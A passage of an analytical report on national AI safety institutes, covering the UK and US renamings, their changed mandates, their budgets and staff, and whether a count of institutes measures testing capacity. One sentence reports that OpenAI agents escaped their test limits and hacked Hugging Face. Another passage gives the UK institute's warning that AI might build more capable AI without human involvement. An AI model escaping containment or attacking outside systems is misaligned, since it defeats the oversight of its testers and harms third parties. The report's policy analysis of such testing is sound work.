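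## What the number shows after renamings and changed mandates

The UK and US institutes and the Network have all dropped "safety" from their names. The strict count is still ten because it is based on mandates, and both institutes still test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The two institutes' purposes did change with the renamings, and the American one now has no permanent leader and is closer to the White House.

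### From safety to security in the UK

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were AI that helps people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

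The institute also got new work. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a team to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament named the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among the institute's partners.

Observers took the new name to mean that the institute would stop working on bias and free speech. That would narrow its mandate, since the 2023 founding paper listed biased outputs among the harms to test for. The OECD, however, describes the mandate as broader than before, covering both safety and security. Both descriptions are partly right, because the institute took on more work on crime and gave up some on harm to society. It had planned from the start to test whether AI could help with cyberattacks and weapons.

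The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from a US research group, criticised the defence partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' own cyber vulnerabilities are a danger. The partnership alone does not show that the UK institute helps to deploy such systems. But an institute that depends on defence bodies for expertise may find it harder to criticise how they use AI.

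Work on losing control of AI, the most distinctive part of the original mandate, has continued. In late November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies that use AI to build their next models. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the passages Burnham read to MPs, including a warning that AI might come to build more capable AI without any human involvement. The institute also said current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

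The UK government also records it as the same organisation. It closed the old institute's entry in its register on the day of the announcement, gave a change of name as the reason, and listed the new institute as the successor.

The AI Security Institute "is part of the Cabinet Office", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, though some sources place it elsewhere. Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026, and responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's own website still placed it in the science department in October 2026. Some reference works place it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, probably because the same changes created that office with its own AI taskforce.

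### The American institute's two new names

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. NIST (2025) told its staff and partners that the centre would keep operating within the agency.

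The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also gained two tasks with a different purpose: assessing the state of international AI competition, which ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists among its duties, and defending American technology against what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation. The new mandate omits the original plan to write technical guidance for regulators' rulemaking.

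In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes a favourable view of the change, which is that "the Institute's core mission" continued because it had support from both parties. This view is fair about testing, but lobbying against other countries' rules is a new job that fits awkwardly with neutral evaluation.

The second renaming, to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is also confirmed. NIST's official page for the centre has that title, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October. The change follows President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", which *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces to a presidential action that September. *Trump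 and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the label as an attempt to shift the narrative about the technology. Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

The mandate hardly changed this time. The centre's duties on guidelines and voluntary standards, as SSTI reproduced them in 2025, are nearly identical to those on the current page, with "SI" in place of "AI".

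The planned move to the White House matters more than the name, but it is less certain. Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cited two former government officials as saying that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The centre formally remains in NIST, whose head is also its acting director.

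Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre also needs stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later.

ABC News also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. The claim about publishing is no longer quite true, because by 5 December NIST was inviting comments on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. But the public still needs test results as well as a guide to testing. NIST's listed evaluations from 2026 include two of Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. If the centre published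 results only for foreign models, it would still pass the strict rule but be much less useful to Americans who want to know about the models they mostly use.

### The Network's new name

In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government described the network as a way to share good practice in measuring and evaluating AI. The UK institute became its coordinator.

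The old name no longer fit most of the network's ten members, since only Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea then had an operating institute with "safety" in its English name. The new name also describes the work fairly well. The members' joint tests of AI agents covered cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, and since the renaming they have published key practices and open questions for evaluators. But "measurement" could equally refer to tests of speed or accuracy unrelated to safety.

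### Counting by name or by work

The table applies two alternative tests to the ten institutes in the strict count. One requires "safety" in the name, and the other requires evidence that the institute still carries out safety evaluations.

| Institute | "Safety" in the name | Recent safety evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| UK | No | Yes |
| US | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes |
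| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Likely |
| France | Depends on translation | Likely |
| India | Yes | Unclear |
| Australia | Yes | Unclear, opened in June 2026 |
| Germany | Depends on translation | Unclear, founded in August 2026 |

Six institutes pass the name test, or eight if France's and Germany's are included. The French *sécurité* and the German *Sicherheit* can each mean either safety or security, so the name test is not a good rule, because its result depends on how those words are translated.

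Five institutes clearly meet the evaluation criterion. South Korea's and France's probably do too, since both countries have had institutes for more than a year and belong to a network devoted to evaluation. Counting those two brings the total to seven. The other three may well be running tests, so the total could be as high as ten.

The two tests give similar totals but count different institutes. The name test excludes the UK and the US, which have some of the best-documented evaluations, and includes India, whose testing is hard to confirm. It also gives the wrong trend. All six institutes in the strict count at the end of 2024 had "safety" in their names. Over the next year, the UK and the US changed their names and India joined, so the name count fell to five, while the strict count rose to eight.

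### Differences in money, staff, access and powers

Each institute counts as one, whatever its size. ABC News puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The other figures below are older or cover several years, and the dollar amounts use approximate exchange rates.

| Institute | Budget | Rough yearly amount in US dollars | Date of figure |
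|---|---|---|---|
| UK | About eight times the US figure | 80 million | November 2026 |
| US | $10 million a year | 10 million | November 2026 |
| South Korea | 10–20 billion won a year, planned | 7–14 million | October 2024 |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | 8 million | October 2024 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | 7 million | November 2024 |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | 5 million | May 2026 |

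On these figures, the UK accounts for about two-thirds of the six budgets combined. Economists measure concentration with an "effective number", which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. It would be six if the budgets were equal, but here it is about two, so the money is as concentrated as if it were split equally between two institutes.

The gap will probably widen. The British government promised its institute an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over four years, that would be £30 million a year, several times the American centre's whole budget. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives a larger figure of £500 million, but that money also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

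Staff numbers are less complete. The British institute had over 100 technical staff in October 2026. In October 2024, Japan's had about 23 employees and South Korea planned to hire at least 30. Both may have grown since, but probably not enough to match the British institute.

Access to models before release depends on agreements with developers. The AI Security Institute tests leading systems before the public can use them, and by February 2026 it had access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Reuters, the American centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. Smaller institutes are at a disadvantage because a developer close to a release has good reason to work with one or two experienced testers rather than ten.

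None of the six can compel a company to hand over a model. When MPs and peers asked about giving the British institute powers, ministers replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Parallel Parliament records this answer in July (*AI Security Institute*, 2025) and a similar one in October. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That September, a committee chair wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow.

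The EU's AI Office, which only the broad count includes, can evaluate developers' models and require them to fix serious problems.

### Does the count still measure state capacity?

There is a good case for a government having its own institute. It gives the government staff who can run tests, or at least judge tests run by others. Some of this work, such as Singapore's tests in languages other than English, is also hard to leave to another country.

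Small institutes can also do useful work without privileged access. Developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download, so an institute needs no agreement to test them. The British institute found that two recent open models, the same two that the American centre evaluated, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that tested only open models would therefore learn what the leading systems could do about half a year earlier. Its results would come late for preventing harm from a new release, but in time to help a government prepare its defences.

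The counterargument is that most of the capacity is in very few places. In November 2026 Burnham offered the British institute's expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Other institutes would benefit from both. But if they mainly reuse British methods, a flaw in those methods would affect them all, so their agreement with British findings would be weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent tests.

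The count is also a poor indicator of lost funding. If either the UK or Australia closed its institute, the strict total would fall from ten to nine, but the combined budget of the six institutes in the table would fall by about two-thirds with the UK's closure and about 4% with Australia's.

The count best shows how many governments have chosen to have their own testers, and that number has clearly grown. It is a poor measure of how much testing takes place, which depends heavily on the UK's spending and on a few companies' willingness to share their models.
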